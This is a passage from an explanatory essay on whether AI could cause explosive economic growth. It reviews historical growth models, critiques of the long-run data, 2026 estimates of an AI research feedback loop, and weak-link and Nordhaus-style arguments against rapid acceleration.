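Hanson reasons that if another growth mode arrives and the speed-up is again between 60-fold and 250-fold, the world economy will double every week to every month. Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by those numbers gives three weeks to three months instead. Hanson's faster range fits the May 2000 draft of the paper, which estimates that the industrial mode, once fully established, doubles output every 6.3 years.

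That estimate has been inaccurate so far. In the draft's preferred model, the industrial mode would become the larger part of the world economy around 2020, and growth would speed up as it did. But world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

The forecast also depends heavily on how one joins the curves. In the preferred model, the next doubling time is between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In a simpler model from the same draft, which fits almost as well, it is from about 18 days to 4 years. The projected dates of the next transition vary as much, and several of them, including 1976 and 1996, have already passed. The record shows that growth has sped up enormously more than once, but two transitions are too few to show how large or how frequent such changes are. Hanson wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" another one within a century.

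### Growth that feeds on itself

A rival account explains the acceleration by a single loop, which *A note on historical economic growth* describes as more ideas leading to more output, more people and then more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer based a well-known 1993 model on this loop. It relies on the fact that any number of people can use an idea at the same time, so every farmer can use the design of a better plough even though each plough serves only one farmer.

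Suppose each person has the same small chance of finding an improvement, and each improvement raises productivity by the same percentage. Doubling the population then doubles the growth rate of productivity. In a society near subsistence, parents use extra food to raise more children, so population grows along with productivity. The population's growth rate therefore rises in proportion to its size.

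A more general version of this equation is

y' = s·y^(1+B)

where y is the size of the population or economy, y' is its rate of change, s is a constant and B measures the strength of the feedback. If B is 0, this is ordinary exponential growth. If B is greater than 0, the percentage growth rate rises with size, and each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. With a B of 1, doublings might take 100 years, then 50, then 25. An endless series of them fits into 200 years, so the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Three researchers who fitted such a curve to world population in 1960 put that date at Friday 13 November 2026. World population growth peaked later that decade and has since more than halved.

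Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a version with random shocks, such as a plague or a lucky invention. Using world output since 10,000 BC, he estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the last. Output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the simulated futures, and the chance that it never does is practically zero.

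Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. It could expand enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys natural resources it needs. He does not believe that output could become infinite, which would break the laws of physics.

The 2047 date also depends on the economy returning to a trend it has fallen behind. If the projection instead starts from the actual 19-year doubling up to 2019 and shortens each later doubling by Roodman's factor, it reaches infinity around 2060. Even the later date requires the next doubling to take only 13 years, although the last one showed no sign of such a speed-up.

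### Why the feedback stopped

The loop broke because parents had fewer children as countries grew richer, so additional output raised incomes instead of population. According to Roodman, American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per head kept growing at about 1.7 per cent. *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), an essay from the blog Slate Star Codex, plots how the doubling time of the world economy shrank for most of history, on a course to reach zero in the early twenty-first century.

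Bloom and colleagues measured how much harder new ideas have become to find. Growth continued because rich countries offset this difficulty by putting a rising share of their people into research. That share can't rise forever, and if population also stops growing, the same theory that explains the past acceleration predicts a slowdown.

### How much the ancient data can bear

Estimates of world output in 5000 BC are partly guesswork. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found most of the sources behind the long-run series extremely unreliable. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The more reliable series, some based on archaeological remains, fit the idea of a continually rising growth rate slightly less well than the rough ones. Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly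 rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that a one-off change explains this at least as well as a ten-thousand-year trend.

He also questions the mechanism in Kremer's model. Estimating one of its important parameters from more recent data can make the acceleration disappear, and the history of farming suggests that innovation mattered less to early growth than it does in the model.

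In reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to use, since a 50 per cent error in the population of AD 1 would change the result. But he thinks that discarding them removes only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. The growth rate kept rising after 1500, where the data are better, and three separate exponentials fit those centuries badly. A model with three growth modes also has more parameters to adjust than a single curve, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong.

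Christiano is right that the better data show acceleration over several centuries, as the British figures do. But those centuries include only one major transition, which is not enough to establish whether growth generally speeds up as the economy gets larger. The long record therefore gives little reason to expect explosive growth at any particular date. It is more useful for identifying the mechanisms behind growth, because we can then ask directly whether AI would restore the link that broke.

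### Machines that do research

AI could restore the link between higher output and more researchers because people can copy software. Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, and richer parents don't have more children. A company with a capable AI researcher can run another copy as soon as it has the chips. More output would then pay for more chips, which would run more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output again.

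Hanson's article gives three reasons why machine workers would speed up growth, even if they were no cleverer than people. Companies could build them much more quickly than families can raise children, which alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so machine workers would keep getting cheaper. And a larger computer industry would improve computers faster. Hanson had in mind copies of scanned human brains, but the argument applies to any machine that can do most mental work.

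The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. That doesn't follow, because although each generation of AI may speed up research, the next improvement may also be harder to find. Growth accelerates only if the speedup outweighs the added difficulty.

### Measuring the loop in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to compare the two effects. They ask whether AI progress would speed up if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This requires

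r × e × c > 1

where r is how much research effort improves algorithms in the long run, e is how much better AI adds to research effort, and c is how much better algorithms improve AI.

Past data suggest that r is about 1. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to reach a given capability, and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Each tripling of efficiency has therefore needed a tripling of effort to keep progress at the same pace. The estimate for c is 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a tripling of efficiency would raise the index by about 7 points.

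Those 7 points would have to triple research effort without any new staff or chips, which is about 15 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual return from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. The best public Claude model had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, 7 points would not quite double research effort, so the loop would slow down unless companies kept adding people and chips.

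The true return is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because coding is only part of research. But an average can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those would have been worth 19 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing. In a METR note (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

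Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. The share of research decisions on which AI did better than Anthropic's staff rose from 50 per cent with the Claude models of 2025 to 64 per cent with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which shows that its staff find AI useful but does not measure how much faster they make discoveries. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that write entire files, but treats AI that fully builds its successor as a future possibility. Naam's figures, which show slower gains on real work at OpenAI, are also evidence against a strong feedback loop.

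In a more direct test, AI models tried to improve an AI training method without human help. People in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models a highly improved version of the method and up to $10,000 each to spend, and that the models contributed little. People had needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each further 1 per cent improvement, though METR considers this figure very uncertain.

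*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents used in R&D to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. The robots save a lot of work at first, but progress soon depends on people again. This could produce a temporary spurt of growth.

The calculation leaves out a slower feedback loop, in which better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips and data. This loop is clearly operating inside AI companies, and it could speed up progress even if better algorithms alone could not. But it depends on power plants, chip factories and public consent. Local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

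Rapid progress in AI research would not necessarily lead to rapid economic growth. Since AI learns most easily from work that a computer can check, it might become extremely good at improving algorithms but get better only slowly at running a hospital.

### Weak links

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones give the best-known reason to doubt that AI will cause explosive growth. They argue that production, like a chain, is limited by its weakest link. As machines make some tasks cheap, the remaining tasks take up more of the total cost and limit output. This extends Amdahl's law from a single job to the whole economy.

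How strict the limit is depends again on the elasticity of substitution, here between the automated tasks and the remaining ones. Suppose tasks that make up 30 per cent of costs become free, and the elasticity is 0.5. Output is then

Y = 1 / (0.3/x + 0.7/h)

where x is the amount of the automated tasks and h the amount of everything else, both starting at 1.

| Automated tasks (before = 1) | Output if everything else stays fixed |
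|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 1.42 |
| Unlimited | 1.43 |

Output can rise to at most 1/(1 − 0.3) times its current level, a gain of 43 per cent. Spread over twenty years, that would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, roughly doubling American growth in income per head. This would be a very large gain but not explosive growth, and growth would return to its old rate afterwards.

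The result is sensitive to both assumptions. With an elasticity of 0.25, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for software production, output could rise by at most 13 per cent. With 0.8, it could more than quadruple, and with 1 or more there is no limit. Everything else may not stay fixed either. If all the workers and equipment that did the automated tasks moved to the remaining ones, h would rise by 43 per cent and output would double. Such moves can be slow and painful, as they were for the handloom weavers, but economies have usually made them over decades.

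The weak-link argument also explains how growth could stay fairly steady through two centuries of automation. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output would double if the tasks that make up half of costs became free, and quadruple if the tasks that make up three quarters of costs did. If automation takes over about 3 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 3 per cent a year. Mechanical looms, electric motors and computers may all have been part of this process.

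### If automation reaches nearly every task

Critics of the weak-link argument reply that AI may automate more than 30 per cent of tasks. By the same formula, automating 99 per cent of tasks would raise output a hundredfold, as in Amdahl's law. If machines could do everything, including building more machines, no human task would be left to hold back growth. Physical constraints such as energy, materials and the time experiments take would still limit it.

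Hanson describes how this could happen suddenly by picturing tasks as a landscape and machines' abilities as a rising sea. Where the land slopes, the water advances gradually. But if many human tasks are about equally hard for machines, they form a plateau, and a small further rise floods them all. The example of falling engine costs and horses works the same way. A long period in which automation only slightly affected growth would then be weak evidence that its effect would stay small.

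Hanson expected a plateau because copies of human brains would be about as good as people at nearly everything. Today's AI does not look like that, because its abilities are very uneven. It is excellent at programming and poor at manual tasks. The weak-link argument is therefore strong as long as people are still needed for a substantial part of the work, but it becomes much weaker if researchers find a general way to improve AI at the tasks where it lags.

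### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus turned these arguments into predictions about economic statistics. Kishtainy cites his tests for an approaching break in growth, which Nordhaus first published in 2015. They concern how easily cheap computing can replace other goods that people buy and other inputs that firms use.

On the buying side, the relevant measure is how the share of spending on information goods changes as their price falls. Suppose they make up 10 per cent of spending and their price drops by three quarters. If the elasticity of substitution between them and other goods is 0.5, their share falls to about 5 per cent, because people buy more of them but not enough to offset the lower price. If it is 2, their share rises to about 31 per cent. The fast-improving part of the economy can dominate spending and pull total growth up towards its own pace only if its share rises in this way.

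On the production side, if machines were replacing labour throughout the economy, owners of capital would receive a growing share of national income, approaching all of it in the extreme case. Capital would also grow faster than output, and productivity growth would accelerate. Nordhaus concluded from his results that a break in the growth rate was not near.

His figures predate generative AI, and the tests are better at detecting a break than predicting one. In the horse example, the engines' share of farm work would have stayed at zero until shortly before the collapse. Statistics that show no break today are good evidence that explosive growth has not begun, but much weaker evidence that it won't begin in the 2030s.

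The strength of the research loop should be visible earlier inside the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much of their research budgets these companies spend on running AI. They want companies to publish that share, along with how much each new model adds to their researchers' output.
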